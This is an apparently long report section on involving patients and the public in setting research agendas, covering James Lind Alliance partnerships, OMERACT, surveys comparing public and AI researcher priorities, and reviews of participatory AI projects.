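The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative, exists to close such gaps. Its priority-setting partnerships bring patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on a ranked list of unanswered questions. The alliance has supported more than 200 of them, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*. A typical partnership goes through these steps:

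1. Someone proposes a topic and finds the money. A patient, clinician, charity or researcher may start, but *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* notes that the money cannot be commercial.
2. The organisers form a steering group of patients, carers and clinicians, with an adviser from the alliance.
3. The group surveys people who live with the condition or treat it, usually with an open invitation to say what they want research to answer.
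4. An information specialist, with help from the steering group, sorts the replies, merges similar ones and rewrites them as questions that researchers could study.
5. The group checks each question against recent systematic reviews, which gather all the good studies on a point, and drops those already answered. Between 40 and 70 questions usually remain.
6. Patients, carers and clinicians vote in a second survey, which cuts the list to 20 or 30. According to *Ethics and health research priority setting*, the votes of patients and carers carry the same weight as those of clinicians.
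7. Between 12 and 30 people meet in a workshop. They discuss and rank the questions in small groups, change groups at least once, and finally agree on a top ten.
8. The partnership publishes the list, tries to interest funders and researchers, and keeps track of what happens.

The rules exclude drug companies, other businesses, and researchers who are not also clinicians, patients or carers. This answers much of the objection about sponsors, because nobody with a product or research programme to protect can vote. Participants can still lose part of a question when it is reworded at the fourth step. The organisers also choose the topic at the start, and a person with three illnesses may find that no partnership covers how those illnesses interact.

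### What happened to the lists

Most questions on the lists did not lead directly to a funded study. Tatum's dissertation, *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, analysed 525 top-ten questions. Funded research was under way or complete for 17 percent of them. The figure was 45 percent under a broader definition that also included steps such as a funder's commissioning brief or a doctoral project.

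Questions were more likely to receive funding if they were near the top of a list or were about evaluating treatments. So were questions that specified a group of patients, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, as a conventional clinical trial does. Well-specified questions are easier to fund, but the pattern suggests that the questions most like existing research are the most likely to be pursued. A question about how families cope may be just as important but may take another year to turn into a proposal.

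Even the 17 percent is an upper limit on what the lists caused, because some of those studies might have gone ahead anyway. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships. Researchers told them that a place in the top ten helped them argue for a study they already planned, and gave some of them the confidence to keep applying. Nobody reported that a researcher had changed plans to take up a priority, or had dropped a topic because it was missing from a list. Several interviewees worried that applicants would make a favourite idea fit a broad heading. The sample was small and hand-picked, but it included people who had good reason to remember any successes.

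At least one partnership, on asthma, appears to have succeeded. It ranked breathing exercises among its priorities, and a funder then paid for a randomised trial of them. Crowe and colleagues quote Stephen Holgate, who chaired a group of British respiratory researchers, as saying that without the partnership nobody would have recognised how much support the subject had. He does not say the question was new, and the partnership seems to have usefully raised the priority of an existing question rather than introduced a new one.

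Questions could also change meaning when they reached funders. A partnership on young people's mental health wanted to know how parenting styles affect the results of treatment. Funders read this as a question about parents with mental health problems, which much existing research already covered. Another funder issued a call for proposals without consulting the partnership, and worded it so badly that no researcher could write one. Many partnerships held workshops to turn priorities into projects, but few invited patients or carers.

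An example from the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the main public funder of health research in England, shows how much such an invitation can matter. A partnership on childhood disability had asked about managing continence problems, and the institute invited proposals for a survey of how the National Health Service managed them. Parents working with applicants pointed out that this would miss everything families did at home. The applicants said so in their proposal and won the grant, and two of the parents became co-investigators. The parents changed the question after a sponsor had already written it, which is unlikely according to the sponsor objection, though the funder had nothing to lose by agreeing.

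Lists of research priorities needed an organisation's backing to lead to studies. The same person led partnerships on eczema and on cellulitis, a skin infection, but only eczema had a patient society that could press for the research. In Lyme disease, where doctors dispute the nature of the chronic illness, the patient organisation could not recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group. Seven years later, nobody in the UK had studied its priorities.

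In 2015, members of a children's emergency medicine network in the UK and Ireland drew up a list of research priorities from their own suggestions, without patients or families. When the network set out to refresh the list about a decade later, studies across several hospitals had addressed most of the priorities. The researchers had chosen questions they wanted to study and had the means to study them. Their list did better than most partnership lists on the survival check, but it offers no support for participation on the counterfactual check. The researchers acknowledge the absence of patients as a limitation.

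Public money is now available for research on some of the listed priorities. Health and Care Research Wales' *2025/331 NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships rolling funding opportunity* advertises a standing call for research on partnership priorities under the institute's programme for health and social care delivery. Many non-drug questions belong in delivery research, so the call could improve their chances of being funded. Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2025), in *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises*, report that critics still say such exercises have minimal effect and miss people who are hard to reach. They suggest supplementing the exercises with tools such as ChatGPT, which would be faster and cheaper. Doing so might also make it harder to tell which questions came from patients.

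### A new measure for arthritis

Patients can change what many studies measure without changing any single study's research question. Rheumatologists founded OMERACT in 1992 to agree on what trials of arthritis treatments should measure. Its original core set of measures for rheumatoid arthritis covered swollen and tender joints, pain, disability, overall ratings by patient and doctor, and a blood test for inflammation, but not fatigue. Patients first joined an OMERACT conference as participants in 2002 and said fatigue was among the worst parts of the disease. Researchers then checked whether existing questionnaires could measure it reliably, and in 2007 the group published a recommendation that trials record fatigue alongside the core set wherever possible.

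Some rheumatologists had already studied fatigue, but the patients persuaded OMERACT, whose recommendations shape trials around the world, to treat it as something a drug should improve. A company may still ask whether its drug works, but a drug that calms the joints and leaves people exhausted no longer looks like a complete success. The lasting effect depended on OMERACT's authority over what trials measure, since adding a fatigue questionnaire to one trial would have changed little elsewhere.

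Evidence from the United States covers more studies but is a weaker test. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a large funder of research comparing treatments, requires applicants to involve patients and others with a stake in the results. In a 2019 study, Laura Forsythe and colleagues at the institute coded what 126 articles from PCORI-funded projects said about how these partners took part and what difference it made. Investigators described partners helping to choose outcomes, adapt treatments to patients' needs and enrol participants. Many called the contributions valuable, and a few mentioned trade-offs.

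These articles came from researchers whose funder required involvement, and the funder's own staff coded them, so both groups had little reason to dwell on partners who changed nothing. The study also did not compare these projects with similar ones that had no partners. It is useful for identifying what partners can influence, mostly data and measures, but it cannot be used to estimate how often the research question would have been different without partners.

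### Partnerships on digital technology and AI

The alliance's project closest to AI was a partnership on digital technology in mental health care, which Chris Hollis and colleagues reported in 2018. In its first survey, 644 people submitted 1,369 questions. The organisers removed those that were out of scope or already answered, leaving 134. Another 628 people helped cut these to 26, and workshop participants chose the final ten. The top question was about the benefits and risks of delivering mental health care through technology instead of face to face, including the effects of losing human contact.

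A company selling a therapy app would probably rather ask how to keep people using it. The partnership's question allows for the answer that an app should not replace a therapist, so participants could in principle say no. The question was not new in 2018, however, because psychologists had already run trials comparing internet therapy with in-person meetings. Its top ranking showed that patients, carers and clinicians still considered it unsettled.

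Language models have since made the question more pressing, but recent efforts to update the agenda have mostly relied on specialists. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (Birk, Kochhar and colleagues, 2026), an editorial in a digital mental health journal, calls for studies of how such tools work, whom they benefit and when they may cause harm. This overlaps a good deal with what the partnership wanted eight years earlier. The partnership's list may have influenced the field, or informed people may tend to arrive at similar questions regardless.

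No completed James Lind Alliance partnership on AI itself appears to exist, so there is no top ten to report. The nearest exercises had different participants:

- For Song and Ekezie (2026), in *Research priorities for data science and artificial intelligence in global health*, 51 experts scored 155 research ideas on criteria such as feasibility, equity and the likely effect on disease.
- Ramessur, Carson and colleagues, in *Establishing Research Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Approaches in Dermatology*, gathered questions from clinicians, because most studies had concentrated on diagnosing skin cancer from pictures.
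- Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports workshops in the spring of 2026 with 78 members of the UK public. They put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption, but the topic was how to regulate AI in health, not what to study.

Researchers on a project called AI-Multiply wanted to use AI on large sets of health records from people with several long-term conditions, and they asked public partners which outcomes would be useful to predict. According to *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research*, the partners prioritised individual experience, while the researchers looked to what the existing data and the health service's priorities allowed. Because the partners were asked what to predict, they could name a different outcome, but had no obvious place to say that prediction was the wrong use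 of the money.

### What carries over to AI

The Quebec design would transfer fairly easily to AI testing. A developer or a public testing institute could give several evaluation teams the same menu of possible tests, add users or affected people to half the teams at random, and compare the choices. Judging by the extra cost in Quebec, money is unlikely to be a major obstacle. An AI version could improve on the original by letting participants add tests to the menu, and by checking a year later which tests the organisation had run.

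OMERACT also has a plausible counterpart in AI, where researchers depend on shared benchmarks much as rheumatologists depend on shared outcome measures. If users persuaded the maintainers of a widely used benchmark to measure a harm it had left out, many laboratories would have to report it. However, AI has no single body with OMERACT's standing, and a company can choose which benchmark results to publish.

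The partnership model is harder to transfer to AI, mainly because much health research has public or charitable funders who can adopt a list of priorities. The NIHR hosts the alliance's secretariat and runs a call for its priorities, and charities can show a top ten to their trustees and donors. According to *How to incorporate patient and public perspectives*, many health funders also require applicants to show that their question matters to patients. A public AI grant programme could issue a similar call now, but much AI research happens inside companies that have no obligation to respond to users' ranked priorities. The commercial drug trials are probably a better guide than the charities to how those companies will behave.

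The alliance's ban on industry would have a drawback in AI as well. It would protect the ranking from developers' influence, but it would also exclude most of the people who know which questions their systems and records could answer. A compromise might let developers supply facts before the vote but not take part in it. Patients also usually have a diagnosis, a clinic and often a charity through which organisers can find them. People rejected by a hiring algorithm may have none of these, and no profession works with them as physiotherapists worked with people with bad knees.

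Partnerships and trials would also be too slow for some questions about AI. A partnership's public vote alone usually takes one or two months, and a funded trial takes years, by which time developers may have replaced the model several times. Questions about one product's wording would be out of date by then, but a question such as what people lose when a machine replaces a human therapist would still be relevant. Participants in the 2018 partnership ranked that question first.

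## Surveys comparing what users and AI researchers want studied

Inviting users and affected people to help set the research agenda would change it little unless their priorities differed from those of AI researchers, and even then organisers might still ignore them. Surveys can show whether priorities differ, but not what organisers do about it. They can also miss differences that emerge later, because people often find new questions by talking to each other, as the Norwegian unionists did, and they answer a questionnaire before those discussions start.

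Health researchers have compared patients' questions with registered trials and found a large mismatch. Nobody appears to have compared users' questions with funded AI research projects. The closest evidence comes from surveys that ask the public and AI researchers about their hopes and worries.

### Similar worries and different hopes

The largest of these surveys, from University College London (UCL), is reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of the number invited. About 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The team reused questions from surveys of the British public, including one the Office for National Statistics ran in 2023. Although the researchers lived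 in 92 countries, the team found no substantial difference between those in the UK and those elsewhere.

In one survey question, respondents picked from a list the ways, if any, that AI might make people's lives worse. Researchers and the public both chose disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime most often. Among researchers, 77, 65 and 59 percent chose these, respectively, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while researchers' was less social interaction.

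Researchers and the public disagreed far more about benefits. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the public. This gap may matter more for the choice of research questions than the agreement about harms. Among people who worry about personal data, those who expect a useful product will ask how to protect the data, while those who expect nothing useful may ask why anyone is collecting it.

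In the United States, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 5,410 adults with 1,013 experts for Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. The public sample is nationally representative. The experts had written papers for or presented at 21 AI conferences, some of them on policy, social science or ethics, and their answers represent only those who replied. Both groups rated their concern about particular outcomes:

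| Share extremely or very concerned about | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |

As in Britain, the two groups largely agreed about false information. They differed most about jobs, so giving the public a say could change research priorities. Experts also differed by gender, with 63 percent of men expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 36 percent of women and 17 percent of the public. In the UCL survey, 8 percent of women and 4 percent of men named bias as their main worry. Hiring different researchers might therefore change some research questions even if no users took part.

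Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that only a third of the American public surveyed had ever used a chatbot by August 2024, compared with 98 percent of the experts. The nonusers could still be affected by AI, for instance when employers use it to screen job applicants. Chatbot use has probably spread since then, so a new survey might find different gaps between the public and experts.

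### How wording changes the gap

Survey results conflict on whether researchers are more accepting than the public of training AI on other people's work. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found a wide gap when they asked 76 practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among practitioners, 31 percent were in favour and 64 percent against, compared with 4 percent in favour and 90 percent against among the public.

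O'Donovan and colleagues found almost no gap between university researchers and the British public on whether companies should need explicit permission. Given several options, including a system that lets creators opt out, 47 percent of the researchers chose explicit permission. In an earlier poll, 37 percent of the public did, but a quarter answered "don't know", compared with 5 percent of researchers. Without the "don't know" answers, both figures are about half.

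The samples may explain part of this difference. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people fill in each other's surveys, so their public sample may have stronger opinions than most people. The answer options also matter, because someone who would accept an opt-out system can say so in one survey but has to pick a side in the other. An organiser could cite the first survey to argue that the public needs a say in research on training data, or the second to argue that researchers already speak for the public.

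### When researchers want to hear from the public

The UCL team also asked researchers about public involvement. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, concludes that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning later, when there is a technology to discuss, rather than early, when people choose goals and questions. The report also concludes that researchers tend to think the public's main problem is a lack of knowledge. Researchers who believe this will probably explain the technology to people before giving them a say in decisions about it.

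This preference fits the sponsor objection's prediction that organisers will invite people after choosing the question, but it suggests a different cause, which is that researchers may prefer late involvement even when no sponsor requires it. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 0.1 percent of the researchers who answered, a handful of people out of some 3,700, mentioned a lack of public involvement.

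Researchers don't feel they control the agenda either. Most of those surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues said the technology industry has too big a role in setting AI research priorities. They also wanted more government funding for AI in healthcare and education and were much less keen on military AI. The funding question comes closer than any list of worries to measuring what people want studied, and it would be useful to ask the public the same question in the same words. If researchers with doctorates and university posts think companies set the priorities, persuading researchers to share the public's concerns may not change much. The gap between what the public wants studied and what sponsors want could matter more, but none of these surveys measures it.

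The UCL survey was part of Public Voices in AI, a British project that ran from April 2024 to March 2025 with £850,000 of public research money, according to the University of Sheffield's *New UKRI project*. The project's *How to build the AI-enabled society* lists its other work, including a national survey of over 3,500 people, a review of more than 300 studies of public attitudes, and projects led by groups such as the Migrants' Rights Network and the Workers' Observatory. It also reports an "enormous appetite" for public involvement, especially among the people AI has harmed most. This finding may well be true, but it suited the project's purpose, which was to promote such involvement.

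Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* describes how the project of that name also had a panel of public advisers, made up of six people who had taken part in earlier discussions about AI. The organisers recruited them in June 2024, two months after the project began. At their first meeting, in July, they discussed which uses of AI the survey research should ask about, and in August they considered which communities the planned projects would miss. The questionnaire for AI researchers had gone out on 20 June, before the panel first met. Connected by Data, which ran the panel, says it led to tangible improvements. These were most likely in the data and measures, because the funder and the research teams had settled the main questions before the panel existed.

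### Uses and harms that lay people think of themselves

People answering a questionnaire can only choose harms that its designers have listed. In *Particip-AI* (2024), Mun and colleagues asked lay people to list the harms themselves. Participants first imagined uses for a hypothetical system called Tech-X and for another version called Tech-X 10, so that the researchers could compare ideas about near-term and distant AI. They then described the benefits of a use they had imagined, the harm someone could do by misusing it, and the harm if it failed or worked badly. They also considered what would happen if nobody developed it, which let them conclude that nobody should build the system, an answer few surveys allow.

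The ideas of the study's 295 participants leaned towards personal life and society, while most commercial AI development targets business. Mun and colleagues also compared the harms participants raised with those experts had described, and reported some that complemented the experts' lists, such as distrust of AI and of institutions. Political scientists have studied distrust of institutions for decades, so that harm was new mainly to lists of AI risks. It could still suggest a new study, such as one testing whether people trust a benefits office less after a chatbot has misinformed them, even if the office corrects the mistake.

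For *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked 106 people in the United States to write short stories about how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society, and to explain why these effects mattered to them. The researchers sorted the effects into desirable and undesirable ones, connected them to the writers' values, and looked for differences between groups of writers. A story can include details that a tick-box question would leave out, such as who else in the family reads the chatbot's messages. But the researchers decide how to group the stories, and they can lose an unusual worry by putting it in a broad category such as "privacy". Anyone claiming that an effect was new would also have to check it against expert lists and earlier research.

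### An agenda that experts wrote

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is a prominent research agenda written by specialists. A committee of eight scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wrote a draft based on the International AI Safety Report (an evidence review backed by 33 governments) and earlier agendas, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft at a conference in April 2025 and sent comments. They came from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society, but the list of contributors includes no trade union, patient group or consumer organisation.

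The following comparison of this agenda with the surveys is original to this reference. Of the British public's top three worries, the agenda covers cybercrime in the most detail. It calls for tests of whether models have dangerous cyber capabilities, and for studies of how much a model helps an attacker. It lists misinformation and privacy as subjects for field tests, alongside labour, inequality, mental health and education. Loss of control over advanced AI has its own subsection, although, according to the agenda, experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

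The list of field-test subjects does not mention human connection, customer service or payment for authors whose work trains a model, though it includes mental health, which is close to human connection. The agenda also excludes policy research and concentrates on general-purpose AI, which rules out other questions. For example, it probably would not cover whether a welfare office should be scoring families. This scope is reasonable for a document about technical safety, and economists and lawyers study many of the missing subjects. But a funder that treated the agenda as a complete list of what needs studying about AI would miss them.

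In 2026 the organisers repeated the exercise with contributors from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives some harms to ordinary people much more prominence. Its summary for policymakers has separate entries on child safety and sexual images, and on mental health and consumer protection. Contributors attribute the change to incidents, including suicides involving chatbots and a sharp rise in AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented. Affected people therefore influenced the agenda through what happened to them, without being asked what they wanted studied, much as blind photographers influenced computer vision. This raised the priority of existing subjects more than it added new ones, since the 2025 agenda had already named mental health and deepfakes as subjects for field tests.

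Users might have worded the new questions differently. The 2026 agenda recommends monitoring chatbots in use to identify people who may be vulnerable. This could save lives, but a company would have to examine private conversations for signs of distress. Use of personal data without consent was among the public's top three worries, so users might first have asked whether people would accept such monitoring, or whether it would stop them from confiding in the chatbot. Topic lists cannot reveal this kind of disagreement, because users and researchers would both tick "mental health".

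### From a worry to a funded study

The same worry can lead to different research questions. A person who is very concerned about job losses may want a forecast for her occupation, evidence on whether retraining works, or a check on whether her employer's new system does the job as well as the staff it replaced. Pew's figures show that the public worries more than experts about jobs, but not which of these studies people want. Finding that out requires asking them, and the health partnerships needed two surveys and a workshop to turn patients' replies into ten questions.

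Survey writers influence the answers they get. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise an earlier survey of 2,778 AI researchers, run by an organisation interested in existential risk, for asking how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When they asked an open question instead, only about 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, which the team presents as a corrective to the focus of AI safety research. But the team counted "alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" separately. Together the four categories come to about 10 percent, if no answer fell into more than one of them, which is close to the figure for malicious use, the largest single category. The team could have merged other categories too, so neither total is enough to establish how much researchers care about such risks. A person's greatest worry is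 also a poor guide to how much research a danger needs, since someone may worry most about a likely danger and still want money spent on an unlikely but much worse one. Tech Brew also points out that the answers date from 2024, before reasoning models.

Even an open question can exclude people. Helena Hollis, a researcher at Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that asking what AI can do and how to develop it invites only certain people to answer. A warehouse worker may have little to say about developing AI but a lot to say about the software that sets her pace. Closed lists can help by reminding people of dull but common problems. Worse customer service ranked fourth for the British public, but none of the categories the UCL team drew from researchers' own words covers it.

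Stated priorities may also have no effect. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined three countries whose governments had invited public comments on AI risks, and found that much of what citizens said did not make it into policy. The governments had also made little effort to hear from a wide range of people. This evidence concerns policy rather than research grants. Nobody seems to have checked whether the public's worries about AI are reflected in a funder's budget, as Tatum did for patients' priorities in health research.

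## Reviews of participatory AI projects and interviews with the people who run them

Surveys can show that the public and AI researchers want different things, but organisers decide what to do about the difference. To study those decisions, several researchers have collected participatory AI projects and coded what participants could influence in each. Two large collections seem to contradict each other. In one, a tenth of the projects involved people to shape the system's scope and purpose. In the other, about two thirds have a record of participation at problem formulation, the stage when a concern becomes a question or task.

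### What participants could influence in 80 papers

For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues searched computing and AI conference papers for projects that had used participatory methods to design an AI system. They left out papers that only called for participation or criticised it. The remaining 80 covered subjects including schools, healthcare, public services and content moderation. Two of the researchers coded why each team had involved people, what those people could influence, who they were and how they took part. Their scale has four modes (consult, include, collaborate and own) and draws heavily on Arnstein's ladder. In the "own" mode, participants help to write the research questions and decide how the group will make decisions.

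Most of the projects sat at the consulting end:

| What the coders found | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The team asked people for their preferences or values | 68 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| The team involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
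| Participants could influence the model, for instance its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Community members took part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Participants could rule out AI | 0 |

Of the 68 teams that asked about preferences or values, 57 engaged people only once, mostly after the team had decided what the system was for or in sessions limited to the interface. A single session leaves no room for second thoughts like those that led the Norwegian metalworkers' project to scrap its plan. None of the 80 papers described early discussions with participants about how they would take part, when someone could naturally have asked why the project needed AI.

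The figure of eight for scope and purpose is an imperfect guide to how many questions changed, because the coders recorded the team's goal in involving people, not the result. A team may have invited people to rethink the purpose and then changed nothing, or asked only about screen layouts and ended up with a different project.

The zero in the last row means that none of the teams in the reviewed papers let participants refuse AI, but it doesn't measure how often participants would have refused if given the option. Delgado and colleagues collected papers that described the design of an AI system, so, as they point out, these were AI projects by definition. If participants had persuaded a team to drop AI and hire two more caseworkers, the team would probably not have written a paper that met the criteria.

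### An atlas that points the other way

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes an online atlas of 131 participatory AI initiatives. The atlas builds on Maria Isabel Magaña and Katie Shilton's review of 95 projects and adds cases from research papers, public registers, charities and volunteer networks. For each initiative, it records the stages at which participation occurred, according to public documents. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

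| Stage | Initiatives out of 131 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

An initiative can be counted at several stages, and the average is about two and a half. People most often took part before the system was built or during checking or oversight, and seldom while engineers were building the model. The low figures for training and development matter little for the research question, since people can help decide what a model is for without working with its training data.

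### Why the counts differ

The reviews' different inclusion criteria could explain much of the gap. Mushkani included an initiative only if it had a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions about the problem, the data, the model, its deployment or its oversight. Most participants in Delgado's collection could change only the interface, which is not on that list.

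Delgado's projects allow a rough estimate of how much the rule might matter. Eight aimed to let people shape the project's purpose and eight let them influence the model, so between 8 and 16 would qualify for the atlas on those grounds, depending on the overlap. At least half of these would be projects that aimed to let people shape the purpose. Their share of all qualifying projects would probably be lower than half, because others might qualify through decisions about data or deployment, which the 2023 paper doesn't count separately. It would still be higher than a tenth, although nobody in any of the projects had gained more influence.

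The atlas also includes 39 initiatives that communities lead themselves, its largest group. The website of Masakhane, the African translation network, is the main source for five entries. Speakers of a language who start their own translation project have formulated the problem before any outside researcher arrives. But these initiatives can't account for the whole difference. Even if all 39 are among the 85 entries with participation at problem formulation, the other 46 make up half of the remaining 92 entries in the atlas.

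Coding by stage also counts more projects as problem formulation than coding by purpose would. Suppose the hospital worried about missed appointments asks patients, before building anything, how a prediction model should work. The atlas could reasonably list this workshop under problem formulation because of when it happened, even though the patients had no chance to replace the prediction with a study of bus timetables. Mushkani is aware of the distinction and includes "decision influence" in the atlas's scheme, meaning signs that people's input changed a decision. The paper gives no totals for it, although they would be more useful here than the stage counts.

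Practice may also have improved. Of the 131 initiatives, 96 began in 2021 or later, and some are too recent for the 2023 review to cover. But the two collections differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't show whether practice improved or the reviewers counted different things.

Mushkani warns against treating the totals as estimates of how common participation is. The searches ran mainly in English and German, and half the entries come from North America and Europe. The curators gave 98 entries the top grade for evidence and 25 the lowest, and marked 24 as candidates for further review. They kept some borderline cases because a city's public register documented oversight of an algorithm. Such a register may offer residents a useful complaints form, but filing a complaint is very different from choosing what researchers study.

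A third review, *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025), examined how 37 AI projects recruited people. Unlike the first two, it found that most participation took place while teams were developing a dataset or monitoring a system already in use. The participants were typically people who would use the system to make decisions, or people who created and labelled data. But Kim and colleagues chose projects for their variety and stopped looking when new ones revealed no new recruitment methods. They also took some cases from earlier reviews, including Delgado's, so their results are not independent of those reviews.

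Two further reviews, by Feffer and colleagues and by Corbett and colleagues, were closer to the 2023 findings. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) report in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* that Feffer's review found many projects only developed computational methods for eliciting people's preferences, and that Corbett's found more informing and consulting than equal partnership. Together, the reviews suggest that when academic papers describe building a system, participants seldom got to reconsider its purpose. Outside those papers, people helped formulate the problem in dozens of documented initiatives, but it is unclear how many of these ended up with a different problem.

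### What a project would have to record

Reviewers depend on what organisers write down. Mushkani proposes that participatory projects record at least the stage, the groups involved, the decisions they influenced, and the mechanism that turned their input into decisions. This would make it harder to present an afternoon workshop as shared control.

The counterfactual check would also need a version of the question dated before the participants joined. Without one, reviewers would have to rely on the organisers' memory. The survival check is difficult too, because only 29 of the atlas's 131 entries give an end year.

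### How organisers lose control of the question

Interviews can show what happened between inviting people to participate and publishing the paper, but they are a poor way to find out how often it happened. Delgado and colleagues approached 23 people who had written papers in their review and interviewed the 12 who agreed. Seven worked at universities, three in industry, and one each at a non-profit and a public body. The interviewees described projects that the review had already coded, so their accounts help explain its counts but don't independently confirm them.

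The interviewees had often hoped to give participants more power than they managed to. Many could discuss how to deploy an AI system but not whether to deploy it. One described performance targets that "come from the top of the organization" and said that getting participants' interests onto the list meant fighting management. Another had to include the project's sponsors, who were paying for the work, in the discussions as stakeholders.

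University researchers had other constraints. They needed to publish quickly, find money for students and satisfy tenure committees, and some had to fit their projects into a single semester. One had planned several years of work, hoping to get a grant. When money runs out in such a project, the community partners are usually the ones left waiting.

Careers also affect which problems researchers take on. Kim and colleagues interviewed five people from their own networks who had experience of participatory AI. Several felt they had to produce a technical contribution from a collaboration, and one explained that a senior researcher has to find a problem of the right size for a student. A food bank may mostly need help tidying its spreadsheet, but a doctoral student can't publish that work at an AI conference. The student will look for a part of the food bank's work that calls for a new algorithm,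 even if no sponsor has asked for one. So some of the narrowing attributed to funders in the sponsor objection would probably happen without them.

Three of the five interviewees said that non-profit partners were no longer using algorithms the researchers had built for them, because the researchers had moved to other universities or the partner had changed how it collected data and made the algorithm obsolete. Another non-profit never adopted the algorithm for daily work, but the research helped with its administration and benefited the people it served. An abandoned tool is therefore weak evidence that a project failed, though it suggests that whether the tool could be built may have received more attention than who would run it in later years.

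Encouragingly, interviewees who stayed in contact with community organisations for years began to receive requests from them. One recalled a contact who asked for help, and the conversation led to a joint project. Participants who make the first approach have a much better claim to have set the research question than those who answer a recruitment email. Unfortunately, such relationships take years to build, and Kim and colleagues found that researchers without existing contacts often got no reply to their first messages.

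### Who takes part, and who stands in for them

Organisers also narrow the question when they choose whom to invite. Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed 18 people who organise participation in machine-learning projects, seven of them on projects outside North America and Europe. The organisers usually gave priority to a system's intended users, such as doctors using a diagnostic tool. They found it much harder to involve people who are affected by a system but never operate it. One organiser said that patients were nowhere near taking part in developing algorithms, and another asked whether someone who only consumes a product needs to be included.

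Doctors may ask whether a diagnostic tool saves time, and a patient may ask what happens to people it wrongly clears. If organisers invite only the doctors, they can hold a long and sincere consultation without hearing the patient's question. Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for projects with a reputation for success, so practice elsewhere may well be worse. They spoke only to organisers, and a patient might describe the same project differently.

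Some of the reasons for leaving people out are practical. One of Kim's interviewees regretted omitting a group, but involving it might have added years to the study because of obstacles with the ethics board. One of Delgado's interviewees admitted starting with the people the team could easily contact, which left out the people the system was supposed to benefit.

When the right people are hard to reach, organisers sometimes use substitutes. Delgado and colleagues describe projects in which teachers played the part of children, actors trained to play patients helped to design a counselling bot, and employees of a technology company represented the social groups they came from. In other projects, specialists in user research met the participants and passed on what they had heard. One algorithm designer said colleagues had talked to the participants a lot, while the designers hardly got to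 talk to them at all.

The third substitute is a statistical model. A team shows people pairs of options, records which they prefer, and trains a model to vote on their behalf. One interviewee used this method in a project on allocating resources. At first, a participant might care only about getting resources nearby, but after several comparisons might start to think about poverty and income elsewhere. The interviewee compared the task to hitting a moving target, because many participants' priorities had changed a good deal by the end.

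This instability was a nuisance for the person designing the model, but it is also what we would hope to see in people thinking about a question. With a little more of it, they might have asked why the resources were so scarce. A trained model can't question the scarcity, because it only chooses between the options it receives. Actors and teachers have more freedom, but they are likely to raise the concerns they imagine other people have.

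Organisers usually cite lack of time for these shortcomings, and fairly. An interviewee from industry told Delgado's team that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that two hours is better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because brief participation can do harm if it exploits people or replaces something better. For a research question, whether brief participation is better than nothing probably depends on what organisers claim afterwards. Two hours with tenants may improve a form considerably, but it wouldn't justify claiming that tenants have approved the housing algorithm.

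### Inside commercial AI labs

Companies are harder to study. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) sent 47 personal invitations and got 12 interviews, held between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine were with practitioners at companies ranging from start-ups to large firms, and three were with outside experts. Generative AI was just becoming popular then, and some of the companies may have changed since. The interviewees were already interested in responsible AI, so they should have been more likely to know of good examples.

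The interviewees knew of few examples of participation. Most could list participatory methods but felt unable to say much about what their own company did. When companies did consult outsiders, they generally chose subject experts and mostly asked about a product's design or usability. Groves and colleagues conclude that participation gave the public no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies. Secrecy might partly explain why interviewees said so little, since one suggested that publishing the details of a method could give away intellectual property.

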